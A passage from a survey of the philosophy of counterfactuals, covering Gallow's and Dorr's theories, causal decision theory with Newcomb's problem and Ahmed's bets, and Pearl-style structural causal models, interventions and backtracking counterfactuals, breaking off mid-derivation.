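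Gallow's theory assigns no truth value to the conditional "if you had chosen differently, either a law would have failed or the initial conditions would have been different", because its antecedent and consequent together involve all three variables. For the same reason, it assigns none to the opposite conditional, "if you had chosen differently, the laws would have held *and* the initial conditions would have been the same". Gallow says he isn't sure how to extend the theory to such cases, or whether anyone should.

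He defends this silence by arguing that two things can each be outside your control even though their conjunction is not. In an example from Thomas McKay and David Johnson, you could have tossed a coin but didn't. You had no way to make it land heads or to make it land tails. But you controlled whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because you could have tossed it. Perhaps the same is true of the laws and the initial conditions.

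The example shows that control over a conjunction is subtle. Still, in every possible world where you choose differently, either a law fails or the initial conditions are different, so it is hard to accept a theory that doesn't let us say that one or the other would have happened. Gallow grants that the English sentence has a true reading, but he doubts that this reading tells us anything about what you control.

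Several of the eleven objections in Schwarz (2023), *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, concern Gallow's test for influence. On this test, one variable influences another only if the second follows the first in all the nearby worlds. If nearby worlds are like Lewis's, your choice seems to influence whether there is a miracle, since there is one if and only if you choose differently than you actually do. Gallow avoids this by including worlds where you make your actual choice in a slightly different way. These also contain miracles, so miracles no longer follow your choice. Schwarz objects that nearness then can't be similarity, because no world is more similar to ours than ours is.

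Another of his objections concerns laws with a constant that could be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1. Suppose that some past event happened, but that if the constant had been 0, the same initial conditions would have led to a history without that event, in which you now bet that it never happened. Consider a model whose variables are your choice, the initial conditions, and whether the laws have this general form. Every combination of values is possible, so the model seems to be allowed. If we change only your choice, the constant must be 0, so the model implies that if you had bet that the event never happened, you would have won. The past changes along with your choice because the variable for the laws doesn't specify the constant.

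### Counterfactuals in decisions

*Causal decision theory* says that you should choose the option that you expect to bring about the best results. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave it a counterfactual form in 1978. In Gallow's notation, with $>$ for the counterfactual, the expected utility of an option $A$ is

$$U(A) = \sum_{o} \Pr(A > o)\, D(o).$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes $o$, where $D(o)$ is how desirable an outcome is to you and $\Pr(A > o)$ is your probability that it would come about if you chose $A$. The rule is to choose the option with the highest $U$. The formula does not specify what else changes when you suppose that you choose $A$, so which option has the highest $U$ depends on how you read the counterfactual.

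Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how much the reading matters. You may take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A being that is very good at predicting such choices has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Suppose the being is right 99% of the time and your utility is the number of dollars you get.

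First hold the prediction fixed. Let $q$ be your probability that the million is in the opaque box. Your choice can't change what is there, so

$$U(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q,$$

$$U(\text{both}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,q + 1{,}000\,(1-q) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000.$$

If $q$ is one half, these come to $500,000 and $501,000. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever $q$ is and however accurate the being is.

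Now read the counterfactuals as backtracking ones, as Terence Horgan did in 1981. If you took only the opaque box, the being would probably have predicted that, and the million would probably be there. If you took both, it would probably have predicted that instead. Then

$$U(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000,$$

$$U(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

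On this reading you should take one box, and the same is true for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. The options, payoffs and formula are the same as before, but the supposition now includes unstated changes to the prediction and to the contents of the box.

*Evidential decision theory* gives the same numbers without using counterfactuals. It replaces $\Pr(A > o)$ with the probability of the outcome given that you choose $A$, so your choice counts as evidence about the prediction. A common argument for it, which Oesterheld and Conitzer mention, is that people who follow causal decision theory tend to leave with less money. Causal decision theorists answer that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that either way you would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Dorr can give the same answer, because on his view the past would have differed only microscopically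 if you had chosen differently, so the prediction and the contents of the box would have been the same.

### Ahmed's bets

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed (2010) looks for a case where even causal decision theorists dislike their theory's advice. In his example, Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is nonetheless free to choose. Billy offers her two bets on the proposition $P$ that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

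| | $P$ is true | $P$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise hand | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2: lower hand | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suppose that we hold the distant past fixed. $P$ depends only on what the world was like at that time, since its reference to the actual laws stays the same whichever world we consider. Suzie's probability for $P$ is therefore the same whichever bet she supposes herself to take. If it is $r$, then

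$$U(\text{Bet 1}) = 10r - (1-r) = 11r - 1,$$

$$U(\text{Bet 2}) = r - 10(1-r) = 11r - 10.$$

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever $r$ is, so causal decision theory recommends it. But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, the past didn't determine her to lower it, so $P$ is false and she loses $1. She also knows that if she lowers her hand, $P$ is true and she wins $1, so the theory recommends a certain loss over a certain gain.

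Ahmed's bet on the laws, as Dorr describes it, has simpler payoffs. Alice is very confident that a proposition $L$ is a true deterministic law. She must affirm or deny $L$, and she cares only about speaking the truth.

| | $L$ is true | $L$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm $L$ | 1 | 0 |
| Deny $L$ | 0 | 1 |

She should obviously affirm $L$. But suppose she is certain that the distant past would have been the same whatever she did. If $L$ is true and she affirms it, then $L$ and the past together entail that she affirms it. So if she had denied $L$, with the past unchanged, $L$ would have been false and her denial would have been true.

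For example, suppose Alice assigns probability 0.80 to $L$ being true and her affirming it, 0.15 to $L$ being true and her denying it, and 0.05 to $L$ being false and remaining false whichever she did. She would speak truly by affirming $L$ only in the first case, so affirming has an expected utility of 0.80. She would speak truly by denying $L$ in the first and third cases, so denying has an expected utility of 0.85. Causal decision theory therefore recommends denying $L$, even though Alice is 95% sure that this law is true. If she foresees this and becomes confident that she will deny it, both expected utilities fall, but the one for denying remains 0.05 higher.

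Both bets depend on the miracle that Lewis's reading requires. The miracle makes Alice's denial true. Suzie raises her hand and wins $10 only in worlds where the past determined her to lower it and a law then failed, so Ahmed describes Bet 1 as a bet at 10 to 1 that the laws will have failed within five minutes. Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, likewise attributes the problem to the assumption that causal decision theory holds the past fixed but not the laws.

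One objection is that two of the four outcomes in Suzie's table are impossible, since determinism rules out winning $10 or losing $10. With those removed, Bet 2 is clearly better. Ahmed answers that a causal decision theorist can't remove them. Before Suzie decides, she gives some probability to $P$, and if the past is fixed, she must give the same probability to $P$ being true if she raises her hand. Similarly, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because it counts outcomes that you are nearly certain won't happen.

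It also isn't enough to say that people aren't free if determinism is true, and so face no decisions, because Ahmed gives a version of the case with laws of chance instead of deterministic ones. These laws make it 80% likely that a certain fact about the distant past obtains given that Suzie lowers her hand, and 80% likely that it doesn't given that she raises it. If the fact obtains, she wins $3 by raising her hand and $1 by lowering it. If it doesn't, she loses $1 by raising her hand and $3 by lowering it. On average, then, raising her hand loses 20 cents and lowering it wins 20 cents. Causal decision theory still recommends raising it, because that leaves her $2 better off whether or not the fact obtains.

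In the published version, *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*, Ahmed still maintains that the theory can avoid the counterexample only through a change that makes free choice incompatible with determinism. Several causal decision theorists disagree.

### Replies to the bets

Dorr replies by keeping Gibbard and Harper's formula and changing what happens in the nearest worlds. If the laws would have been true whatever Alice did, she should affirm $L$. If Suzie had raised her hand, the past would have been microscopically different and would have determined her to do so, so $P$ would have been false. The expected utilities of her bets are then $-1$ and $1$, and she takes Bet 2. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, agrees that causal decision theory gives Ahmed's preferred answers if it uses Dorr's counterfactuals.

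Ahmed objects that this abandons the idea behind the theory. Suzie's choice has no effect on what happened in 10 million BC, so a theory that evaluates choices by their effects shouldn't let the state of the world at that time vary with her choice. Dorr replies that people naturally defend taking both boxes with counterfactuals about what they would get. It is also hard to say exactly how counterfactuals and causation are related, so he sees nothing unstable in a theory of choice based on counterfactuals.

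Gallow thinks that Dorr has only moved the problem. He adapts Ahmed's bets so that both are about a condition $X$ that you are certain holds. Bet *a* pays $10 if $X$ holds and nothing otherwise. Bet *b* pays $1 if $X$ holds and $11 otherwise. You should surely take *a*, at least when $X$ is only that no miracle occurs, or only that the initial conditions were a certain way. Causal decision theory gives the following advice under the three accounts of counterfactuals.

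| What $X$ says | Lewis | Dorr | Gallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no miracle | *b* | *a* | *a* |
| The initial conditions are the actual ones | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Both of these | *b* | *b* | no answer |

On Lewis's view, *b* looks better by $1 in the bet about miracles, whichever option you are going to take. If you are going to take *a*, you will get $10, but if you had taken *b*, there would have been a miracle and you would have got $11. If you are going to take *b*, you will get $1, but if you had taken *a*, there would have been a miracle and you would have got nothing. On Dorr's view, the same is true of the bet about the initial conditions.

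Dorr has some defence here, because the bets that cause trouble for his view are much more outlandish than those that cause trouble for Lewis's. A description of the early universe that settles whether you take a bet must give a huge number of quantities to an enormous number of decimal places, so nobody could even entertain it, whereas a deterministic law may be simple enough for someone like Frank to spend a career on. One could offer a bet that the initial conditions are "what they actually were", but Dorr notes that there is then no possible situation in which *a* fails to pay out.

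Gallow's own theory gives the ordinary answer to the first two bets. He thinks it's unclear what you should do about the third, so he doesn't count the missing answer against causal decision theory. Schwarz finds this hard to believe, because if it is rational to accept a deal that pays when there is no miracle, and to accept one that pays when the initial conditions are the actual ones, it should be rational to accept a single deal that combines them.

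Suzie's original bet may be harder for Gallow than his adaptations of it, because $P$ concerns what the past and the laws jointly determine. If the nearby worlds contain miracles, her choice doesn't influence $P$, so we hold $P$ fixed and Bet 1 is again the better choice. If they contain different pasts, $P$ is true in every nearby world where she lowers her hand and false in every one where she raises it. Gallow's test then seems to imply that she influences the state of the world in 10 million BC, an implication his theory was meant to avoid.

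In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren also blame the standard account of counterfactuals rather than causal decision theory. They offer two repairs. The first adds *impossible worlds*, where things that could not be true together are true together. Suzie could then suppose that she raises her hand while both the past and the laws stay the same. But Closure would still imply that she didn't raise her hand, so we need some other way to stop contradictions from spreading. The second repair describes the bets with *rigid designators*, expressions that pick out the same thing in every world. If Alice's bet is explicitly about whether $L$ is true in the actual world, a miracle in some other world where she denies $L$ should make no difference to whether she speaks truly.

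Other philosophers question whether the cases are decisions at all. Gallow names James Joyce as one of them, and reports that Dorr considers some of the cases too far-fetched for us to judge reliably. Dorr's objection may hold for a bet on the exact state of the early universe, but it is less convincing for Alice, who only has to say whether she believes a law of physics.

Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that the problem remains for every theory that evaluates an option by supposing that you take it, regardless of what else the theory treats as changing. He uses two cases. In the first, you choose whether to endorse or deny deterministic laws that your evidence supports, much as Alice does. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. Causal decision theorists want to endorse the laws in the first case and take both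 boxes in the second, and Elga argues that no such theory allows them to do both. If he is right, Dorr's way of holding the laws fixed gives the right answer in Alice's case but also recommends taking one box in Elga's version of Newcomb's problem.

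## Interventions in causal models

In a deterministic causal model, as in a deterministic world, nothing can be different unless a law fails or the starting conditions change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes this dilemma and puts the computer scientist Judea Pearl on Lewis's side, because Pearl breaks a law and keeps the starting conditions. But the laws in a causal model are much narrower than laws of nature. Each is an equation for one variable, and Pearl breaks only the equation for the variable that the antecedent is about.

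### Equations with a direction

A *structural causal model* has three parts:

- a set $U$ of *background conditions*, which are inputs that no equation in the model explains;
- a set $V$ of variables that the model does explain;
- a set $F$ of equations, one for each variable in $V$.

Each equation has the form

$$V_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i),$$

where $PA_i$ stands for the variables in $V$ that directly cause $V_i$, and $U_i$ for the background conditions that bear on it directly. The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the other way round. Most authors work with *acyclic* models, in which no variable is a cause of itself, even indirectly. We can then list the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones, and the background conditions settle a single value for every variable.

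Two causal models can fit the same events but imply different counterfactuals. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) gives an example in which lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns. If either one is enough to start a fire, the equation is $\text{Fire} := \max(\text{Lightning}, \text{Match})$, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is $\text{Fire} := \min(\text{Lightning}, \text{Match})$. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burned under the first equation but not under the second.

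The direction of the equations also breaks the tie in Goodman's example. His law about matches has several logically equivalent forms, and one of them supports the conclusion that a scratched match would have been damp. In a causal model the law becomes

$$L := S \wedge D \wedge W \wedge O,$$

and no equation calculates the match's dryness from whether it lights. Someone who supposes that the match was scratched therefore keeps $D$, $W$ and $O$ and works out $L$ again. Goodman wanted to explain counterfactuals without assuming such facts, and a causal model doesn't do that, since whoever writes the equation must already know that dryness helps to cause the flame. It does tell someone with this knowledge which truths to keep.

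### The three steps of a counterfactual

Pearl's operation $do(X = x)$ deletes the equation for $X$ and puts $X := x$ in its place. "If $X$ had been $x$, $Y$ would have been $y$" is then true if $y$ is the value of $Y$ that solves the altered equations under the actual background conditions. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, divides the calculation into three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the background conditions from what we know about the actual situation.
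2. *Action*: replace the equation for $X$ with $X := x$.
3. *Prediction*: solve the altered equations with the background conditions from step 1.

Take a model with three variables:

$$A := U_A, \qquad B := A + U_B, \qquad C := A + B + U_C.$$

Suppose we observe that $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $C = 2$, and we ask what would have happened if $B$ had been 3. For abduction, we solve the equations for the background conditions, which gives $U_A = 1$, $U_B = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $U_C = 2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. We then replace the equation for $B$ with $B := 3$ and solve again. $A$ is still 1, because its equation contains only $U_A$, and $C = 1 + 3 + 0 = 4$.

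| | Actual equation | Actual value | Equation under $do(B=3)$ | Value under $do(B=3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $U_A$ | 1 | $U_A$ | 1 |
| $B$ | $A + U_B$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| $C$ | $A + B + U_C$ | 2 | $A + B + U_C$ | 4 |

The intervention holds three kinds of thing fixed:

- all the background conditions;
- all the equations except the one for $B$;
- every variable that is not an effect of $B$, which here means $A$.

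In an acyclic model, the last of these follows from the other two. A variable that doesn't depend on $B$, directly or through other variables, has the same inputs and equations as before, so it keeps its value.

Apart from the effect on $C$, the only change that "if $B$ had been 3" leaves unstated is that $B$ no longer obeys its own equation. $A + U_B$ is still 1, but $B$ is 3, and the model contains no cause for this failure.

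The abduction step makes the answer specific to the actual case. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use the same three equations with other observed values, and they compare the counterfactual with two other calculations. They assume that the background conditions are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0. If we only learn that $B$ is 3 in an unknown case, $A$ was probably high, and the averages are 1.5 for $A$ and 4.5 for $C$. If we set $B$ to 3 in an unknown case, we learn nothing about $A$, so the averages are 0 for $A$ and 3 for $C$. If we set $B$ to 3 in our case, where we know the background conditions, $A$ is exactly 1 and $C$ is exactly 4.

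Pearl uses the difference between learning and setting to explain the two sentences about Kennedy. People treat "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy" as new evidence, but they interpret "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy" by changing the model so that Oswald doesn't shoot.

### What counts as an intervention

Replacing an equation changes only the model. To test the model's answer in the world, an experimenter needs a manipulation that matches the replacement, and not every way of changing a variable does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses an earlier proposal by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, on which $A$ causes $B$ if a free agent could effectively bring about $B$ by bringing about $A$. Two examples show why a free act isn't enough.

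Low atmospheric pressure causes both low barometer readings and storms. Suppose an experimenter looks up the pressure and freely decides to set the barometer's dial to match it. Storms will still follow low readings, though the dial doesn't cause them. In another example, an experimenter gives patients an inert drug, but being given a drug makes them feel looked after, so they recover faster. Faster recovery is then correlated with taking the drug, though the drug itself didn't cause it.

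The philosopher James Woodward ruled out such cases with four conditions, which he set out in 2003. $I$ is an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ when:

1. $I$ causes $X$.
2. $I$ cuts $X$ off from its other causes, so that the value of $X$ depends on $I$ alone.
3. Any causal route from $I$ to $Y$ goes through $X$.
4. $I$ is statistically independent of every other cause of $Y$ that affects $Y$ by a route that doesn't go through $X$.

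The drug trial violates condition 3, because the treatment also affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug (a *fat-handed* intervention). The barometer case violates condition 4, because the experimenter's choice is correlated with atmospheric pressure, which causes storms by a route that bypasses the dial. Condition 2 corresponds to deleting the equation for the variable being set. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, we could also get $B$ to 3 by adding 2 to the value its equation gives, and $C$ would again be 4. But $B$ would still depend on $A$, so this would not be an intervention in Woodward's sense.

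These conditions don't refer to people or free choice, so a natural event can be an intervention, and it makes sense to ask about causes that nobody could manipulate, such as the moon's pull on the tides. But they do refer to causation, so an account of causation in terms of interventions can't achieve Lewis's goal of reducing causal facts to non-causal ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges.

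### Modularity

Even a manipulation that meets Woodward's conditions gives the predicted result only if the other equations still hold. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) says that an intervention sets $X$ and "leaves all other relationships unaltered". *Modularity* is the assumption that we can replace one equation without changing the others.

Modularity asks more of an equation than that it fit the observed values. In the example, $B$ always equals $A + U_B$ as long as nobody intervenes, so we could substitute this into the equation for $C$ and write

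$$C := 2A + U_B + U_C.$$

This equation gives the right value of $C$ in every undisturbed case, so passive observation cannot count against it. But if we set $B$ to 3, it gives $C = 2$ instead of 4. Only one of the two equations describes how $C$ would respond if something other than its usual cause fixed $B$. To choose between them, we need an experiment or knowledge of the mechanism that produces $C$.

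The assumption can also fail when the equations are right for undisturbed cases. If the device that holds $B$ at 3 also jams the mechanism for $C$, so that $C$ stops responding to $A$, then $C$ will be 3, not 4 as calculated. It isn't always clear whether to blame such a failure on the model or on the manipulation. If a model of the drug trial has no variable for how patients feel about being treated, giving them the drug seems to change the equation for recovery. If we add that variable, the equation stays the same when patients get the drug, and the treatment affects recovery by a second route.

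### The objection from means

In practice, people change a variable by some particular means, and the means usually have effects of their own. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) reports an argument by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined. Two people could reach the same body mass index, one by diet and the other by exercise, and have different chances of dying. The question of what would have happened if someone had been less obese therefore seems to have no single answer until we say how they would have lost the weight.

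Pearl also discusses two related objections. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright points out that people who evaluate a policy want to know what would happen if a government actually carried it out, including everything else it would change. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele notes that for the temperature in a town to be different, the wind speed, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns might all have to be different too. The intervention $do(\text{temperature} = t)$ seems to leave out these unstated changes.

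Pearl replies that $do(X = x)$ deliberately leaves out how anyone would get $X$ to be $x$. It refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that changes $X$ directly. In VanderWeele's example, this means cutting off the influence of wind and air pressure on the temperature, holding them at their current values, and changing only the temperature. Pearl imagines nature changing a person's body fat in this way, without altering their diet or exercise. The idealisation specifies what we mean by the effect of $X$, but it doesn't describe anything a doctor or a government could do.

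Such a question can be useful even when no one can carry out the intervention it describes. No current law could stop everyone from smoking, but a government can restrict cigarette advertising. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it depends on human biology and should carry over to countries where people respond differently to advertisements. If smoking had no effect on cancer, a tax on cigarettes couldn't lower cancer rates by getting people to smoke less.

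In his 2019 paper, Pearl makes the same point with a linear model in which an intervention $I$ affects $X$, and $X$ affects $Y$. If a one-unit increase in $I$ raises $X$ by $a$, and a one-unit increase in $X$ raises $Y$ by $b$, then

$$\text{effect of } I \text{ on } Y = ab.$$

For example, suppose a diet lowers cholesterol by 10 units, and each unit of reduction adds 0.02 years of life. The diet should then add 0.2 years through cholesterol. If a trial finds that it adds 0.5 years, the other 0.3 must come from side effects. Without the idealised effect $b$, we couldn't separate the effect through cholesterol from the side effects.

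This is a good answer to the objection that the idealised question is meaningless, but it doesn't answer Cartwright's question, and Pearl doesn't claim that it does. He says that a causal model can also predict the results of a realistic policy if it describes everything the policy changes. We may not know enough to write such a model. We also can't check $b$ directly if nobody can change cholesterol alone. Pearl proposes testing the other predictions of the model that $b$ comes from, so we can be no more confident in $b$ than in the model.

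Hernán and Taubman's argument is stronger when the variable itself is coarse. Pearl agrees that body mass index is only a rough stand-in for obesity, which he would rather describe with many bodily measurements. People with the same index can have different amounts of fat and muscle, so setting a person's index doesn't determine what body they would have had. Pearl compares such cases to the instruction "paint the wall red or blue", for which a causal model gives a range of answers unless we add assumptions.

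### Surgery and miracles

Pearl presents interventions as a replacement for Lewis's small miracles. Lewis needs a ranking of worlds to find the right miracle, whereas in a causal model the antecedent determines which equation to replace.

The difference matters in the cases that caused trouble for Lewis. Pearl rules out Fine's world, where Nixon presses the button but the wire fails, because the smallest change that ensures the button press doesn't include cutting the wire. Pearl's method also gives the right result in Pruss's case, where a thousand devices stopped the signal after Nixon pressed the button. To suppose that none of the devices activated, we replace their equations. The button press is not an effect of the devices, so it stays as it was, and there is a nuclear holocaust. It doesn't matter that we replaced a thousand equations, because we aren't comparing the size of this change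 with the size of any other.

An intervention also has no equivalent of Lewis's transition period. Suppose the match was lying a foot from the striking surface, and our model includes its position as a cause of whether it gets scratched. If we set "scratched" to 1, the match's position doesn't change, so the model describes a match that is scratched while lying a foot from the surface. This doesn't matter if we only want to know whether there would be a flame. But if we ask about something else that depends on the match's position, the model could give an answer that no real scratching would produce.

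### When the two accounts agree

Despite these differences, the two accounts largely share a logic. Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, compared them through three principles:

- *Effectiveness*: if we set $X$ to $x$, then $X$ is $x$.
- *Composition*: if setting $X$ to $x$ would make $W$ equal $w$ and $Y$ equal $y$, then setting both $X$ to $x$ and $W$ to $w$ would also make $Y$ equal $y$.
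- *Reversibility*: suppose that, with $X$ set to $x$, setting $W$ to $w$ would make $Y$ equal $y$, and setting $Y$ to $y$ would make $W$ equal $w$. Then setting $X$ to $x$ alone would already make $Y$ equal $y$.

Effectiveness and composition hold on Lewis's account too, and Galles and Pearl showed that these two principles are enough to characterise acyclic causal models. They concluded that such models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's account.

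Halpern found that this is right only with qualifications. Every acyclic causal model has a corresponding nearest-world structure that makes the same counterfactuals true. We get it by stipulating that the nearest world where $X$ is $x$ is the one that solves the altered equations. But the converse holds only for nearest-world structures whose variables we can list so that setting a later one never changes an earlier one.

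Halpern gives an example of a structure that fails this test. Three variables, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, are all 0 in the actual world. The next nearest world is $(1,0,0)$, followed by $(1,1,1)$, and all the others are further away. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were both 1, $X_3$ would be 1. If $X_1$ and $X_3$ were both 1, $X_2$ would be 1. But if $X_1$ alone were set to 1, the other two would stay at 0. Together, these three counterfactuals violate reversibility. The general definition of nearness allows this structure, but no acyclic model could produce it, because $X_2$ and $X_3$ would each have to depend on the other.

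Models with causal loops can fail to match any nearest-world structure, even if their equations always have exactly one solution. In Halpern's example, each of three variables switches on the next one in a circle and keeps the remaining one off:

- if $X_1$ were 1, $X_2$ would be 1 and $X_3$ would be 0;
- if $X_2$ were 1, $X_3$ would be 1 and $X_1$ would be 0;
- if $X_3$ were 1, $X_1$ would be 1 and $X_2$ would be 0.

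Suppose that $X_1$ is 1 in a nearest world where at least one of the variables is 1. No world where $X_1$ is 1 is nearer, so $X_2$ must also be 1 there. This world is then also a nearest world where $X_2$ is 1, so $X_3$ must be 1. But by the first line, $X_3$ would be 0. The same contradiction arises if we start with $X_2$ or $X_3$, so no ordering of worlds makes all three lines true.

Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside one of Lewis's axioms, which concerns antecedents containing "or". Their causal models don't interpret such antecedents, so they considered the axiom irrelevant. Halpern shows that an axiom about "or" can still be needed to prove something about sentences that don't contain "or". He knows of no interesting real situation that requires a looped model of this kind, and he suspects that such models represent causation poorly.

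For acyclic models, we can describe an intervention as a move to the nearest world, because Halpern's theorem guarantees that some ordering of worlds gives the same answers as the intervention. The theorem doesn't show that Lewis's four criteria produce that ordering, and in Pruss's case they apparently don't.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

So far, the antecedent has specified which variable to change, and the model has determined the rest. When we ask what caused an event, we may also have to choose some facts to hold fixed. In an example of Lewis's, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown.

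Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, explain how an earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl handles this. Let $ST$ and $BT$ stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, $SH$ and $BH$ for their rocks' hitting the intact bottle, and $BS$ for its shattering. A background condition determines who throws, and the other equations are

$$SH := ST, \qquad BH := BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS := SH \vee BH.$$

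Under this definition, we may hold any variables at their actual values while we change the supposed cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we can hold $BH$ at 0. With $BH$ held at 0, the bottle would have stayed whole if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy's throw, because we would have to hold $SH$ at 0, and Suzy's rock did hit the bottle.

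Halpern and Pass restate the definition so that it no longer mentions equations. Roughly, $A$ is a cause of $B$ when:

- $A$ and $B$ are both true;
- there is some truth $C$ such that if $A$ had been false and $C$ still true, $B$ would have been false;
- $A$ contains nothing superfluous.

We must restrict which truths can serve as $C$, or anything could count as a cause of $B$. With a suitable restriction, the new definition agrees with the old one for acyclic causal models. It also applies to any other theory of counterfactuals, including Lewis's.

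The choice of restriction affects what counts as a cause in some cases. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code, but he runs away and it explodes. On the older definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because he could have entered the right code instead. If $C$ may only list the actual values of variables, then under the new definition the answer depends on what Bob would have done in the nearest world where he stays. His running away is a cause if he knew the code, but not if he would have had to guess. The supposition "if he had not run away" doesn't specify what code he enters, if any, and the two definitions settle this differently.

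The new definition also works when the background conditions can change. Halpern and Pass keep the equations for the rocks but stipulate that in the nearest world where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't throw either. We might imagine that somebody dared them both and that neither would have thrown without the dare. The bottle would then have stayed whole if Billy hadn't thrown, so his throw counts as a cause of its shattering.

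That is the wrong verdict if we want to know whose rock broke the bottle. If Billy hadn't thrown, that would have been evidence that there was no dare, but it wouldn't have stopped Suzy's rock. We can recover the ordinary verdict by including the actual background condition in $C$, so that Suzy still throws when we suppose that Billy doesn't.

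## Backtracking in causal models

In the version of the rock-throwing story with the dare, supposing that Billy didn't throw changes a background condition and leaves every equation unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues generalize this kind of supposition into a method in which the antecedent comes true because the background conditions were different, and every variable still obeys its equation. The unstated co-changes are then changes in the antecedent's causes and the other effects of those changes.

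They illustrate the method with a firing squad, an example of Pearl's. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. In equations,

$$\text{Captain} := \text{Court}, \qquad \text{Rifle}_1 := \text{Captain}, \qquad \text{Rifle}_2 := \text{Captain},$$

$$\text{Death} := \text{Rifle}_1 \vee \text{Rifle}_2.$$

Whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman hadn't shot depends on whether we replace or keep the rifleman's equation. An intervention replaces only that equation, so the court still orders the execution, the second rifleman shoots, and the prisoner dies. If all the equations must hold, either the court orders the execution, both riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies, or none of this happens. The first rifleman then holds his fire only if the court gave no order, so the prisoner lives.

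### A distribution over backgrounds

The firing squad has only one alternative background, but the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$ has infinitely many. The actual values were $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $C = 2$, which came from the background conditions $U_A = 1$, $U_B = 0$ and $U_C = 0$. If we mark alternative values with an asterisk, $B$ is 3 under the unchanged equations whenever

$$U_A^* + U_B^* = 3.$$

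Perhaps $A$ was higher, perhaps $U_B$ was higher, or perhaps both were, and the value of $C$ depends on which.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues deal with this by adding a *backtracking conditional*, or kernel, to the model. This is a distribution $P_B(u^* \mid u)$ that gives, for each actual background $u$, the probability of every alternative background $u^*$. Together with the ordinary probability $P(u)$ of each actual background, it yields a probability for every pair:

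$$P_B(u^*, u) = P(u)\,P_B(u^* \mid u).$$

Suppose that we have observed $Z = z$ and want to know how likely $Y$ would have been to equal $y^*$ if $X$ had been $x^*$. The calculation has three steps:

1. *Cross-world abduction*: keep only the pairs in which $u$ produces the observation $z$ and $u^*$ produces the antecedent $x^*$, and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
2. *Marginalisation*: for each alternative background $u^*$, add up the probabilities of all the remaining pairs that contain it.
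3. *Prediction*: solve the unchanged equations for each $u^*$, and add up the probabilities of those that give $Y = y^*$.

In one formula, where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise,

$$P_B(y^* \mid x^*, z) = \frac{\sum_{u^*,u} P_B(u^*,u)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y(u^*)=y^*\}\,\mathbf{1}\{X(u^*)=x^*\}\,\mathbf{1}\{Z(u)=z\}}{\sum_{u^*,u} P_B(u^*,u)\,\mathbf{1}\{X(u^*)=x^*\}\,\mathbf{1}\{Z(u)=z\}}.$$

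For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. Pearl's "action" step has disappeared, because nothing in the calculation replaces an equation.

The method doesn't dictate a particular kernel. A natural choice makes alternatives less likely the further they are from the actual background:

$$P_B(u^* \mid u) \propto \exp\{-d(u^*, u)\}.$$

The most likely alternative is then the nearest one that makes the antecedent true. This resembles Lewis's account, except that we measure distance between a model's background conditions rather than between whole worlds, and no miracles occur.

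For "if $B$ had been 3", let the distance be the sum of the squared changes in the background conditions, with a weight $w$ on changes to $U_A$. The observations leave only one possible actual background, so we need to minimise

$$w(U_A^* - 1)^2 + (U_B^*)^2 + (U_C^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_A^* + U_B^* = 3.$$

$U_C$ stays at 0, since changing it adds to the distance without helping $B$ to reach 3. Substituting $U_B^* = 3 - U_A^*$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

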